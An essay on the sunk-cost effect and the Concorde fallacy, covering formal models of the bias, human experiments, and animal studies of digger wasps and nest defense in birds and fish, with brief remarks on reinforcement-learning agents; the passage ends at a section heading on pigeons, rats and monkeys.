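# Sunk-cost behavior in animals and what it implies for learned agents

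## What a sunk cost is and how an effect of it can be shown

A sunk cost is a cost already paid that no available choice can recover, such as the price of a non-refundable ticket or the hours spent on a half-finished manuscript. Economists teach that sunk costs should not affect a decision, since they stay the same whatever one does next. The usual rule is to weigh future costs against future benefits and take the action whose benefits most outweigh its costs (Heath, 1995). A choice that follows this rule is forward-looking, meaning that it depends only on the present situation and the expected consequences of each option. Many people appear to break the rule. The sunk-cost effect is a greater tendency to continue because one has spent more, when future costs and benefits are the same. Psychologists and economists have studied the effect in people, and biologists have argued since the 1970s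 over whether wasps, birds, fish and rodents show it too. The same question now arises for computer programs that learn from reward.

Biologists call the effect the Concorde fallacy, after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept developing when it no longer had an economic justification. Dawkins and Carlisle drew the comparison in 1976, in a dispute about parental care. Coleman and Gross (1991) credit the phrase to Weatherhead and to Dawkins and Brockmann, and note that many papers used it although nobody had explicitly defined it. They define it as a decision based on past investment rather than on expected future benefits. Concorde itself is a doubtful example, though. According to an account in the essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, the British government privately thought the plane a commercial disaster and almost cancelled it, but political and legal difficulties made it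 impossible for either government to pull out. A penalty for pulling out is a future cost, and continuing may be cheaper than paying it.

Suppose a builder has spent 8 units on a project that will pay 4 on completion and nothing before. If finishing costs another 5, continuing brings 4 − 5 = −1, against 0 for stopping, so the builder should stop. If finishing costs another 3, continuing brings 4 − 3 = +1, so the builder should finish, even though the project as a whole will then have lost 7. The 8 units already spent don't enter either calculation. Continuing with a project that can never earn back its total cost is therefore not evidence of a sunk-cost effect, because a builder who considered only future costs and returns would also continue when finishing costs another 3.

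### The bias as a price on quitting

The standard formal model of the bias comes from computer scientists. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2017), in *Planning with Multiple Biases*, proposed it for tasks with certain outcomes, and Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias*, carried it over to uncertain ones. Quitting feels to the agent as if it cost λ times what the agent has spent so far. If K is the amount spent and V the expected payoff from going on, the agent continues when

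V ≥ −λK.

With λ = 0 the agent is forward-looking. For the builder with 5 still to pay, V is −1 and K is 8, so the decision flips from stopping to continuing once λ reaches 1/8. Had the builder spent only 2 units, λ would have to reach 1/2 to produce the same mistake. The future is identical in both cases, and the larger past expense lowers the λ needed to continue, as the definition of the effect requires. With 3 still to pay, the builder continues at every λ from zero upward, so that version of the project cannot be used to distinguish a biased builder from an unbiased one.

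Uncertainty makes the bias more costly, because an agent may start something sensible and then find itself unable to leave. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a slot machine pays $10 with probability 1/3. The casino sells the first round for $3 and the next for $4. The first round is worth a third of a dollar on average and the second loses two thirds, so an unbiased gambler plays once. A gambler with λ = 1/3 who loses the first round feels a $1 penalty for walking away, which is worse than the expected loss of two thirds of a dollar, and plays again. A gambler who has the same bias but foresees it works out that starting is worth 1/3 + (2/3)(−2/3) = −1/9 and never sits down, which forgoes a round worth playing. (Over long tasks the losses of an agent unaware of its bias can become enormous.)

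The bias can also be useful to someone who knows about it. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan describe a person who values a yoga class at 19 but feels any immediate cost as twice its size. A basic gym membership costs 1 now and 12, in money and effort, on the day of the class. A deluxe one costs 4 now and 10 on the day. Without sunk-cost bias, this person foresees skipping the class under either membership and buys neither. With a sunk-cost bias of λ = 1/2, they buy the deluxe membership because the thought of wasting 4 units will be just enough to get them to class. Their true payoff is 5, compared with 6 for an ideal planner and 0 if they had no sunk-cost bias and stayed at home.

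In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, a value function gives the expected sum of future rewards from a given state. For the unbiased agent of Kleinberg and colleagues, the value of a position is the average value of the positions that may follow, minus the cost of moving on, or zero if stopping is better. That cost is a step cost, which engineers may also impose in training for each action, each unit of computation or each token (the word or word-fragment that a language model produces at a time). A future step cost rightly discourages the agent from continuing, but once incurred, it is no longer part of the sum. An agent with λ above zero cannot decide from its position alone, because at the same position it may stop after a low-cost route and continue after a high-cost one.

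Utility, the measure of what an agent wants, can be defined over world-states, so that the agent ranks only how things end up, or over trajectories, so that it ranks whole histories. An agent with utility over trajectories may prefer "paid for the ticket and used it" to "paid for the ticket and wasted it" by more than the evening itself is worth. Such an agent will show the sunk-cost effect while pursuing exactly what it wants, so whether the effect exists is a separate question from whether the agent's preferences are incoherent.

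### What a test has to hold fixed

Researchers on sunk costs have looked for two effects, either of which can occur without the other. An agent may continue a course of action because it has already put a lot into it, or it may come to prefer a reward that took more effort to get, even long after the task is over. For example, an investor can finish an aircraft he has grown to hate, and an animal can prefer the food it once worked hardest for without ever having had a losing task to quit. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) draws this distinction for people. In experiments on cognitive dissonance, people who go through something unpleasant without sufficient reason come to like it better, but Arkes and Blumer doubt that anyone begins to enjoy a floundering investment, which usually causes distress.

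Testing either claim requires an experiment that varies past costs while keeping future costs and payoffs equal. To test continuing, the experimenter randomly assigns different amounts of past investment, then gives every subject the same remaining cost, payoff and alternatives, and counts how many continue. To test preference, the experimenter has a subject earn two equally good rewards at different costs and later offers both on equal terms. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) express the condition for the effect in a choice between X and Y as P(r) > P(0), where P is the probability of choosing X and r is the amount sunk into X. They add that r must not change the value of either option. Violin practice doesn't meet this requirement because it makes playing more enjoyable, and a practiced violinist who keeps playing is enjoying the results. Larrick (1990)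 describes a version of the test that people can run on themselves, in which they ask whether they would go to a game if someone offered them a free ticket to it today.

Studies of escalation of commitment examine whether people put more resources into a failing course of action they have already backed. In the typical study, as Garland (1991) points out, every subject has the same sunk cost and the experimenter varies the news about returns. Such a study can show that people keep investing in a failing course of action, but it cannot show that the amount already invested affects their decision.

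It is hard to vary past spending while keeping future prospects equal, because past spending tends to change those prospects or carry information about them. Most often, having spent more means having less left to spend. Someone who has waited twenty minutes for a bus has good reason to expect it sooner than someone who has just arrived does, and Arkes and Blumer accept that continuing to wait is then not a pure case of the effect. Boehne and Paese (2000) examined the same problem in business projects, where money spent and nearness to completion rise together. Garland (1998) argues that completion may replace profit as the goal as the end approaches. Heavy spending can also suggest that much work remains. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, defend many reactions to past costs as rational, and in an earlier version, which *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* reproduces in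 part, they observe that a project still unfinished after heavy spending may simply be a long one. In their analysis, past investment is irrelevant to the odds of success only when the next unit of effort always has the same chance of succeeding.

Past spending may also reveal what a project is worth. Baliga and Ely, in *Mnemonomics*, consider an investor with limited memory who has forgotten why a project looked good but can see how much was spent on it. The investor reasonably treats the spending as a sign of promise. Similarly, buyers may infer from a ticket's high price that the event is better. Using the past as evidence is not the Concorde fallacy. Curio (1987), in *Animal Decision-making and the 'Concorde Fallacy'*, says explicitly that animals can use past information to judge future benefits. Curio reserves the term for behavior that follows past investment itself, whether or not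 the decision turns out well.

The remaining confound is that spending changes what else the chooser can do. A firm that has used up its budget or time can take on fewer other projects, and McAfee and colleagues count such constraints among the rational reasons to continue with the current one. The problem is worse for animals. If raising young wears a parent down, a parent that has invested more can expect to breed less in the future, so its current brood is worth more by comparison. Sargent and Gross therefore describe past investment and expected benefit as necessarily confounded in *Parental investment decision rules and the Concorde fallacy*.

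### The human benchmark

Arkes and Blumer's paper remains the usual point of comparison. In its best-known experiment, the first 60 people to ask for a season ticket to the Ohio University Theater in 1982 paid $15, $13 or $8, in a random order, and the seller explained the discounts as a promotion. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who were buying as couples, leaving 18, 19 and 17 buyers at the three prices, and collected color-coded stubs after each performance. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets each, the $13 buyers 3.32 and the $8 buyers 3.29. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, with no significant difference.

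This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The early differences pass the usual 5 percent threshold only on one-tailed tests, and the analysis covering the whole season found no significant effect of price. Attendance also did not rise steadily with the money spent. Buyers at $13 came hardly more often than buyers at $8, whereas in the λ model every extra dollar strengthens the effect. Arkes and Blumer rule out one confound fairly well, because a $2 discount left buyers only about six cents a week richer, too little to draw them to other entertainment. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, object that the higher price may have suggested better plays. This objection is somewhat weakened by the fact that discount buyers were told about a promotion, and so knew the normal price was higher.

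The questionnaires gave much larger effects. In one, students imagined themselves president of an airline company that had put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90 percent complete, a rival began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10 percent of the funds. In a second version, the company had spent nothing and an employee proposed using the last $1 million to build such a plane. Only 10 of 60 students agreed. The two versions differed in how close the plane was to completion as well as in the money already spent. Arkes and Blumer worried that a $1 million plane might sound shoddy, so they ran the second version again with $10 million. Again 10 of 60 agreed, but the change had also made the proposed spending ten times larger. In a further experiment, students who read the sunk-cost version put the plane's chance of financial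 success at 41 percent, against 34 percent for the others. More optimistic forecasts may therefore explain some of the willingness to continue, or the decision to continue may have led to the forecasts.

The paper's own checks weaken the evidence from another vignette. Students imagined holding a $100 ticket for one ski trip and a $50 ticket for another that they expected to enjoy more, both for the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. When a different group imagined winning a free choice between trips with those prices, 44 of 86 still chose the $100 one. Nobody in that group had spent anything, so the price itself seems to explain most of the choices of the $100 trip, perhaps because students took it as a sign of quality. A scenario about frozen dinners gives clearer evidence. Students imagined that they had cooked two identical dinners, one bought for $3 and one for $5,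 and could eat only one. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and 2 chose the $3 dinner. Arkes and Blumer attribute this to a wish not to appear wasteful.

Experiments with real stakes have produced smaller and less consistent results. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues sold 1,806 people a ticket to a paid counting task, then drew its price at random from a range the buyers already knew, so the price could not indicate quality. Raising the price by $2 lengthened play by 1.1 minutes in a task that took about 14 minutes, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations (one-sided p = 0.054). They also list field experiments with water purifiers, mosquito nets and tutorials that found no effect, and one with school uniforms in Ecuador that found higher attendance among students who had to pay. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found no standard sunk-cost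 bias in a two-stage investment task. Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence for mental effort as mixed.

Ronayne and colleagues report a clearer positive result. They had people earn a lottery ticket with a 10 percent chance of $10 by counting letters, then unexpectedly offered to swap it for one with a 20 percent chance. Of 268 people who had earned the ticket, 23 percent kept it, compared with 7 percent of 197 who had received it free. The groups are not perfectly matched, since only people who counted well earned a ticket, but the effect of merely owning a ticket looks too weak to explain the gap. People's behavior in these experiments depends heavily on how the experimenter makes them invest, so an animal experiment that finds no effect would not by itself show that animals differ from people.

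## Digger wasps and the dispute over parental investment

The biologists' dispute about sunk costs began with the question of which parent is more likely to leave after two animals have produced young together. In 1972 the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers answered it using what he called parental investment. In the definition that Coleman and Gross quote, this is anything a parent invests in one offspring that raises its chance of surviving but reduces the parent's ability to invest in others. Trivers added up each parent's investment over time. The female's total usually starts higher, because an egg takes far more resources to make than a sperm. He argued that at any moment the parent with the lower total is more tempted to desert, since it loses less if the young die. Natural selection should therefore have made the other parent more inclined to stay. A parent could even end up in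 a "cruel bind", having invested so much that it would lose heavily if it also deserted after its partner had left.

Dawkins and Carlisle objected in 1976 to the step from having invested more to having more to lose. Whatever a parent has spent on a brood is gone whether it stays or leaves. What it can still lose by leaving is the brood's future, and two genetic parents have the same stake in that. Unequal spending in the past therefore gives them no reason, by itself, to behave differently now. D. H. Boucher made the same point independently in 1977, as Dawkins and Brockmann (1980) acknowledge in *Do Digger Wasps Commit the Concorde Fallacy?*

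Besides the totals of past investment, Trivers mentioned the deserter's chances of breeding elsewhere, and noted that a deserted parent becomes better able to finish raising the young alone as they grow. Both considerations concern the future, and they can often explain the behavior without the totals. Trivers illustrated the cruel bind with two neighboring pairs of wrens that Rowley had described in 1965. Their young left the nest at the same time, and since neither pair could tell its own fledglings from the others, both pairs fed all six. Then one pair left to raise another brood, and the other kept feeding all the fledglings. But a pair with no regard for past effort might have done the same, because it could not stop feeding the neighbors' young without risking its own.

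### Two offspring and food for one

Suppose a parent has two offspring and can feed only one. The older has already taken 80 units of food and needs 20 more to become independent. The younger has taken 20 and needs 80. A parent that tries to avoid waste will feed the older, because letting it die would waste 80 units instead of 20. A forward-looking parent will make the same choice, because it can raise an independent offspring with 20 more units instead of 80. The older has also survived the early period, when many young die, so food given to it is less likely to be lost. A preference for older offspring therefore does not show which rule parents follow.

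Now suppose the older offspring has been ill and also needs another 80 units, with the same chance of surviving as the younger. A forward-looking parent has no reason to prefer either, but a parent that tries to avoid waste still prefers the older. Using one parent also avoids a problem with comparing two, because any effect of past feeding on the parent's ability to breed again is the same whichever offspring it feeds now.

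Two parents may differ in their ability to breed again. In a 2008 review, Kokko and Jennions agree that Trivers's argument commits the Concorde fallacy, but they note that it can be restated using residual reproductive value, the offspring an animal can still expect from later breeding. If producing eggs has left a female able to raise only one more brood, while her mate could raise three, she gives up less by staying with the present brood. Her past effort then matters because it has reduced her later breeding. Dawkins and Carlisle accepted that past investment can have this effect, but Coleman and Gross complain that Dawkins and Carlisle trivialized it. To establish Trivers's conclusion, one would still have to show that producing eggs reduces later breeding by enough to outweigh other differences between the sexes. Much of the later work on nesting birds and fish concerns how large such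 effects are.

### Desertion as a matter of future gains

John Maynard Smith, who had introduced game theory into the study of animal conflict, published a model of desertion in 1977 that leaves out past totals. It looks for an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, which is a way of behaving that no rare alternative can outdo once nearly the whole population has adopted it. Let P₀, P₁ and P₂ be the chance that an egg survives with no parent, one parent or two parents guarding it. A female who will not guard can lay more eggs, W instead of w. A male who deserts has a probability p of mating again. If the female guards, a male expects wP₂ surviving young by staying and wP₁(1 + p) by leaving, so he should leave when

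P₁(1 + p) > P₂.

If the male guards, the female should leave when WP₁ > wP₂.

Suppose that the three survival chances are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, that W is 10 and w is 6, and that p is 0.5. If its partner stays, each parent does better by leaving. The male then expects 4.5 young instead of 4.2, and the female expects 5 instead of 4.2. If its partner leaves, each does better by staying. The male then expects 5 young instead of 1.5, and the female expects 3 instead of 1. Two stable populations are therefore possible with the same numbers, one in which males desert and one in which females do. Eggs take more resources to produce than sperm in both populations, so that difference cannot by itself determine which parent stays.

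### Two wasps and one burrow

To test for the fallacy, biologists needed two animals that had invested different amounts in something equally valuable to both. They came close to finding this in the great golden digger wasp, *Sphex ichneumoneus*. The solitary female paralyzes katydids, relatives of crickets, by stinging them and stores them in a burrow as food for her larva. Occasionally two females stock the same burrow. The Newtown Bee, a local newspaper, reports that this happens in 5 to 15 percent of nests, citing research from 1980. The two usually end up fighting until one flees, and the winner keeps the burrow and all the katydids both have caught.

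A forward-looking wasp should therefore fight for the total stock. If she has brought two katydids and her rival three, winning is worth five katydids to either of them, because a paralyzed katydid is equally good food for either wasp's larva, whoever caught it. In other disputes, the stakes may be unequal. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) give the example of a territory owner who has explored the ground, settled boundaries with neighbors and built a nest, and so has more to lose than an intruder. Some of that effort still benefits only the owner, since a newcomer would have to learn the ground and settle with the neighbors again.

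Jane Brockmann had been observing the wasps for other reasons when she and Richard Dawkins noticed the pattern. They took the number of katydids in the burrow as its real value and the number each wasp had brought as her past investment. The evidence suggested that each wasp fought for a time proportional to her own contribution, not to the total. *Maternal Investment, Female Rivalry, and a Fallacy* (Fagerström, 1982) describes the same result in terms of who wins, with the female that has invested least being the more likely to give up. Dawkins later admitted that he was disconcerted, and joked that the reason might be the years he had invested in persuading colleagues that the Concorde fallacy was a fallacy.

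A fight ends when the loser leaves, so its length shows the loser's limit but only a minimum for the winner's. If each wasp's limit is proportional to her own catch, the wasp that caught less should leave first, and her catch should determine how long the fight lasts. Fights over a burrow with one katydid from one wasp and four from the other should then last about half as long as fights over a burrow with two from one and three from the other. If each wasp's limit depended instead on the total, which is five in both burrows, the fights should be equally long on average.

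The study was observational, so a female that had caught more katydids may have fought longer simply because she was stronger. An experimenter could rule this out by secretly adding katydids to a burrow or removing them before a fight, which would change the total without changing what either wasp had contributed.

### A rule for a wasp that cannot count

In *Constraints on Perfection*, a chapter of his 1982 book *The Extended Phenotype*, Dawkins gives the explanation that he and Brockmann reached. Perhaps a wasp cannot count the katydids in a burrow but can keep track of some aspect of her own hunting. She then knows only that the burrow holds at least as many as she brought. Suppose that rivals bring two katydids on average, whatever a wasp's own catch. A wasp that has brought two should expect four in the burrow, and one that has brought three should expect five. The second has reason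 to fight harder, although the true total is the same for both. Each wasp uses her past effort as evidence of what she stands to gain, much as Baliga and Ely's forgetful investor takes past spending as a sign that a project was promising.

The best length for a fight also depends on how long a wasp's rivals will hold out, so she cannot choose it from this estimate alone. Biologists call such a contest a war of attrition. Both sides lose the time they spend fighting, and the side willing to continue longest wins. Alan Grafen worked out what should evolve if each wasp knows only her own catch. Dawkins reports that the result is approximately the ESS that Bishop and Cannings calculated in 1978 for a more general version of the contest, and that wasps following it would behave very much like the real ones.

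Dawkins himself raises the objection that one can make almost any behavior look optimal by adding constraints after seeing the result. He replies with Maynard Smith's argument that such models test particular claims about an animal's constraints, while assuming that selection optimizes within them. The defense therefore depends on whether the wasps really cannot assess a burrow's contents. Dawkins says that separate evidence from the same population suggests they cannot. That evidence gives the explanation some independent support, although the fights themselves cannot confirm it.

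A related wasp, *Ammophila campestris*, can make such an assessment. She looks after two or three larvae of different ages at once, each in its own burrow. She visits every burrow in the morning and then brings food through the day. Baerends reported in 1941 that the female adjusted her deliveries for the whole day if he changed the contents before the morning visit, but took no notice if he changed them later, even though she was still bringing food. Dawkins suggests that she limits her inspections because assessing a burrow takes time, if nothing else. *Sphex* stocks one burrow at a time, lays an egg and fills the burrow in, so she has much less use for the ability. Counting would plausibly benefit her too little to outweigh its drawbacks, but nobody has measured either the benefit or the drawbacks.

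### Should a fully informed wasp behave differently?

Coleman and Gross reject this explanation, or at least consider it unnecessary. In their reply to Jokela and Vuorisalo (1992), in *How to Rescue the Concorde Fallacy*, they argue that a wasp that has brought three katydids should fight harder than one that has brought two, even if both know that the burrow holds five. The wasp that brought three has used more of her lifetime supply of time and energy, so she can expect to catch fewer katydids in future, and the five in the burrow are worth more to her by comparison. Coleman and Gross note that Fagerström had already made the same point.

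This is sound as general reasoning about life histories, but it fits the wasp data less well than Coleman and Gross suggest. Their argument depends on a wasp's total investment over her life, whereas Dawkins and Brockmann related fighting to what she had put into one burrow. An old wasp that has stocked many earlier burrows may have little future left but have brought only two katydids to this one, while a young rival with most of her breeding life ahead of her may have brought three. The old wasp should fight harder according to the life-history argument, but the young one should if fighting depends on contributions to the burrow. One katydid is also probably a small part of what a wasp can catch in her life, so it is hard to see how a difference of one could make fights much longer.

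Studying species that can assess a burrow's contents would help decide between the explanations. If ignorance explains the *Sphex* pattern, two such wasps fighting over a shared burrow should fight according to its total contents, whereas if Coleman and Gross are right, the wasp that has invested more should still fight harder. A wasp that knew the total, had the same future prospects as her rival and still fought harder because of her own contribution would show the sunk-cost effect in the strict sense.

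Jokela and Vuorisalo propose to settle the dispute by redefining the fallacy. Under their definition, an animal commits it by continuing a well-defined activity after the cost exceeds the benefit, even if the animal later gains from some other activity. This definition usefully focuses on decisions that biologists can observe. But it also covers an animal that stays too long because it misjudged the future, even if past investment had no influence on it. This is over-persistence, which means continuing longer than the best available policy would, whatever the cause. The definition therefore leaves out the influence of past investment, the part of the original idea that Dawkins and Carlisle disagreed with Trivers about.

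Curio states the general expectation that animals should avoid the Concorde fallacy if natural selection has optimized their behavior. The wasps give little reason to abandon that expectation, since nobody has shown that they ignore information they have about the future. But they do show that it predicts less than it may appear to, because selection can favor a rule only over the alternatives that arise, and those alternatives have drawbacks of their own. Suppose one nest in ten is shared, and counting helps only when two wasps fight over a nest. If having the ability to count reduces her offspring by some average amount per nest, counting must add more than ten times that amount in each shared nest. Otherwise, wasps that judge a burrow by their own past work will leave more offspring than wasps that count.

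## Nest defense and the age of the young

Many animals defend their young against predators, and parents often take greater risks for older young than for younger ones. Birds that only call from a distance when a person inspects their eggs may dive at the same person once the nest holds large chicks. Trivers's account predicts this, because the parents have invested more in large chicks. But a forward-looking parent should also defend large chicks harder, for the same reasons it would feed the older of two offspring.

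Parents also have other forward-looking reasons to defend older young more strongly. Older chicks are easier for predators to find, and a pair that loses its brood late in the breeding season has less chance of replacing it. An increase in defense as the young grow is therefore evidence of a sunk-cost effect only if one can separate the effect of the parents' past investment from the effects of everything else that changes over the same weeks.

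### Sparrows with no time to start again

Weatherhead (1979), in *Do Savannah Sparrows Commit the Concorde Fallacy?*, studied nest defense near Churchill, Manitoba, where the summer is so short that few pairs can nest again after losing a brood. In 169 trials at 20 nests, an observer knelt within a meter of the nest, counted each parent's alarm calls for a minute and estimated how close the bird came. If the chance of nesting again mattered much to defense, pairs that started late should have reached full defense sooner after laying. Weatherhead found little sign of this.

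The difference between the sexes seemed to support the past-investment explanation. Both parents have the same brood to lose, but by the time the eggs hatch the female has invested more, having laid and incubated them. Females called more than males throughout and came closer in all but the last few days. Males began to respond consistently at about the time the eggs hatched, when they also began bringing food. Weatherhead concluded that defense followed past investment more closely than future prospects, but he did not think the sparrows were making a mistake. He suggested that where weather and survival are hard to predict, a bird's past investment in a nest may be its most reliable guide to the nest's future return. This is close to Dawkins and Brockmann's explanation of the wasps' behavior.

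The evidence also fits a forward-looking account. Observers found 22 of the 39 males banded in 1976 again the next year, but only 8 of the 25 females. If females survive less well, they have less future breeding to protect and should defend their nests harder, however much they have already invested. Weatherhead attributed much of the gap to females being harder to spot, and the gap was smaller among birds with known nests (12 of 23 males and 8 of 23 females). These samples are too small to show whether the sexes have the same prospects. The timing of the males' response is also ambiguous, because at 11 of the 20 nests the last chance to start again passed at around the time of hatching.

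### Parents that get used to the observer

Weatherhead's observers visited each nest more than eight times on average. In *Why Does Intensity of Avian Nest Defense Increase During the Nesting Cycle?* (1986), Knight and Temple proposed that such visits caused much of the increase that biologists had reported. In their explanation, the parents call or dive at each visit, and the observer then leaves without doing harm. The parents learn that attacking works and that this intruder is not dangerous to them, so they are bolder at the next visit.

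Knight and Temple tested this on American robins and red-winged blackbirds in Madison, Wisconsin. They visited some nests only once, at stages from incubation to fledging, and others every three days. At each visit a person stood beside the nest, and blackbirds also faced a stuffed raccoon on a pole. At nests visited once, the birds defended older broods barely more than younger ones. Only one of 11 measures in blackbirds, and none of three in robins, rose significantly with the stage of the nest. At nests visited repeatedly, the birds called more, came closer and attacked more often over successive visits. When the chicks were 9 to 12 days old, parents at these nests made 1,244 dives and strikes, compared with 21 at the same number of nests visited once. Knight and Temple also listed 12 earlier studies, including Weatherhead's, in which defense against a human intruder had increased. In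 all of them, the observers had returned to the same nests.

The samples were small, with seven or eight nests for each stage, and all the repeatedly visited blackbirds nested in one separate marsh. But Knight and Temple assigned the robins at random, and birds in the two groups responded similarly at their first visit, so the evidence that visits embolden parents is fairly good. The evidence that the age of the brood matters little is weaker, because a moderate increase in defense with age could easily go undetected in so few nests.

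A much larger set of observations shows such an increase. Shew, van der Merwe and colleagues (2016), in *A Classic Question Revisited in Red-winged Blackbirds*, rated each parent's aggression from 0 to 4 during 4,518 visits to 1,330 nests in Illinois grassland. They compared statistical models in which aggression depended on the age of the nest, the date and the number of earlier visits. Nest age was the strongest predictor in both sexes, and the date and number of visits also helped to explain aggression in males. Repeated visits therefore seem to account for only part of the increase.

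This result still doesn't separate the effect of past care from the effect of the young's future value to their parents. Shew and colleagues treat the age of a nest as a measure of that value, but the care parents have already given also rises with age.

### Williams' principle

The confound between past care and the parent's own future, which Sargent and Gross described in 1985, follows from a principle they named after the evolutionary biologist George Williams. Selection favors animals that maximize their remaining lifetime reproductive success, and effort put into present young leaves less for later ones. A parent should therefore increase its effort until one more unit would reduce its later offspring by as much as it adds to the present brood.

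Suppose that a parent with n young can save a fraction √I of them by accepting a risk I that a predator kills it. If it survives, it can expect f more young in later years. From now on it can then expect

n√I + f(1 − I)

offspring, which is greatest when √I = n/(2f). With four young in the nest and eight expected later, the best risk is 1/16. If looking after this brood has worn the parent down so that it can expect only six later, the best risk rises to 1/9. The parent doesn't consider its past effort at all, yet the more it has spent, the harder it defends. Someone who could not measure f might easily take this for a sunk-cost effect.

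Sargent and Gross proposed an experiment with three groups of parents. The experimenter removes part of the first group's brood soon after the eggs are laid, removes as much from the second group's later on, and leaves the third group's whole. After the second removal, the early and late groups have equally small broods, but the late group has spent more because caring for more eggs takes more work. The experimenter then measures a form of care that doesn't inherently take more effort when there are more young. If parents respond only to brood size, the early and late groups should defend equally. If they respond only to past investment, the late group should defend as much as the parents with full broods. If they respond to both, the late group's defense should fall between that of the other two groups.

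### Half a brood of sunfish

Coleman, Gross and Sargent (1985) carried out the experiment on bluegill sunfish in Lake Opinicon, Ontario, and reported it in *Parental investment decision rules*. Only the male bluegill cares for the young. He fans water over the eggs for two or three days, which takes more effort when there are more eggs, and guards the nest until the young leave. Guarding probably takes about as much effort for a small brood as for a large one.

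The researchers removed about half the eggs from seven nests on the day spawning ended. Four days later, when the eggs had hatched and fanning had stopped, they removed half the young from another 25 nests. They left 18 broods whole. The next day a snorkeler twice moved a model bluegill along the edge of each nest for 30 seconds and counted how often the male bit it. Typical counts, converted back from the logarithms used in the analysis, were about 15 bites for males with full broods, 8 for males that had lost half late and 3 for males that had lost half early. Both differences were significant on one-tailed tests. Disturbance does not seem to explain them, because males disturbed once with the researchers' plastic scoop defended about as hard as males disturbed twice.

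Coleman and colleagues concluded that the males took account of both brood size and past investment, as Williams' principle predicts. The parent in the example above would do the same. It can expect six later young after full fanning and eight after half, so the best risk for it to take is 1/9 for a full brood of four, 1/36 for a brood cut to two late and 1/64 for a brood cut to two early.

But a male that wanted to avoid wasting his past effort would also defend harder after a late loss than after an early one. The experiment equalized the broods of the early and late males but not their future prospects, and the explanation from Williams' principle depends on those prospects being different. Coleman and colleagues found no significant difference in body condition at the end. They had not weighed the males at the start, for fear of disturbing the colony, and they suggest that water retention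 may have hidden a loss. In the related pumpkinseed sunfish, males lose 9 percent of their weight while caring for eggs and young, about three quarters of it while fanning. It is therefore plausible that the late males lost more weight than the early ones, though the difference between fanning a whole brood and half of one must be smaller than the total loss from fanning. A simpler possibility is that the late males, which had guarded a full brood until the day before the test, were still treating it as larger than it was.

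At the end of the paper, Coleman and colleagues argue that natural selection cannot favor suboptimal behavior, and so they assume that animals do not commit the Concorde fallacy. That may be reasonable, but the bluegill results do not test it.

### Swallows, a ferret and a snake

*Causes and Consequences of Variation in Parental Defense Behavior by Tree Swallows* (Winkler, 1992) reports on birds from an experiment on past investment that Winkler had described in 1991. Over three years near Ithaca, New York, he reduced some broods early and others late, leaving one to three chicks where other pairs had five or six. The 1992 paper covers 113 nests, including some outside the experiment. On the 13th and 14th days after hatching, each pair faced a live ferret on a leash on one day and a live rat snake on the other, while hidden observers recorded calls, dives and distances.

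The swallows' defense did not differ significantly among pairs whose broods were reduced early, reduced late or not reduced, and pairs outside the experiment (p = 0.34). The test therefore detected no effect of past investment or of brood size, although a brood of five is clearly worth more to its parents than a brood of two. A test that misses an effect of brood size could easily miss a smaller effect of past investment, so this result is weak evidence against a sunk-cost effect.

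Winkler's observations may explain why brood size made so little difference. In more than 200 trials, he saw no evidence that the parents' attacks would have driven either predator away. The snake ignored them, and the ferret sometimes jumped up at the diving birds, apparently more excited than deterred. If defense does little to save chicks, selection would only weakly favor parents that adjust it to the number of chicks. Winkler also looked for Knight and Temple's effect, but the birds were no more aggressive toward the people handling the predators on the second day than on the first. However, researchers had already visited these parents regularly, so the birds may have had nothing more to learn from repeated visits.

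### Is the fallacy a misleading idea?

In 1991 Coleman and Gross argued that the Concorde fallacy had become a misleading concept for the study of parental care. In a typical test they described, some birds incubate two eggs and others four, until the experimenter takes two from the larger clutches. If the birds that began with four then defend their remaining eggs harder than the others do, biologists say they have committed the fallacy. Coleman and Gross objected, as they later did about the wasps, that parents that have put more into one brood have less left for later ones. Changes in food supply or in the survival of young weaken this connection but do not remove it.

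In response, Jokela and Vuorisalo proposed their narrower definition of the fallacy to exclude lifetime considerations. Coleman and Gross replied that the costs of a momentary decision already include its effect on later breeding, and gave the bluegill as an example. They are right, because a male that risks his life now also risks all his later broods.

Coleman and Gross showed that parents should respond to past investment to some extent, but not that parents respond to the right extent, so their conclusion that the fallacy has no place in the subject doesn't follow. In the example above, a parent whose past work has cut its expected later young from 8 to 7.9 should accept only about 2.5 percent more risk. The best risk would double only if the parent had lost nearly a third of its expected later young. Enlarging birds' broods has on average reduced the parents' survival only slightly,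 so Williams' principle may justify only small differences in defense unless the extra work reduces later breeding in other ways. A much stronger response would need another explanation, possibly a sunk-cost effect.

In a 1987 review, Curio judged that several experiments had shown animals acting on past investment, though in some cases other explanations remained possible. Work on nest defense has since concentrated on future benefits. Shew and colleagues compared three explanations for stronger defense of older young, namely the rising value of the young, the falling chance of nesting again and experience with harmless observers, but did not include past investment itself. Biologists now have good evidence that defense tends to increase as the young grow. They usually attribute this to the young's future value, but the experiments have not ruled out an additional effect of past investment.

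Coleman and Gross suggest a distinction between danger and energy use that could help to test for a sunk-cost effect. When a male fish has driven off a predator that might have eaten him, he has lost only the energy he used. A forward-looking male should therefore not defend his brood harder because of past danger. If he does, even though the encounter used no more energy than a safe one, Williams' principle cannot explain it. The experimenter would also have to rule out Knight and Temple's effect, because a male that has just driven off a dangerous predator has learned that attacking works.

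## Pigeons, rats and monkeys that could quit a losing task

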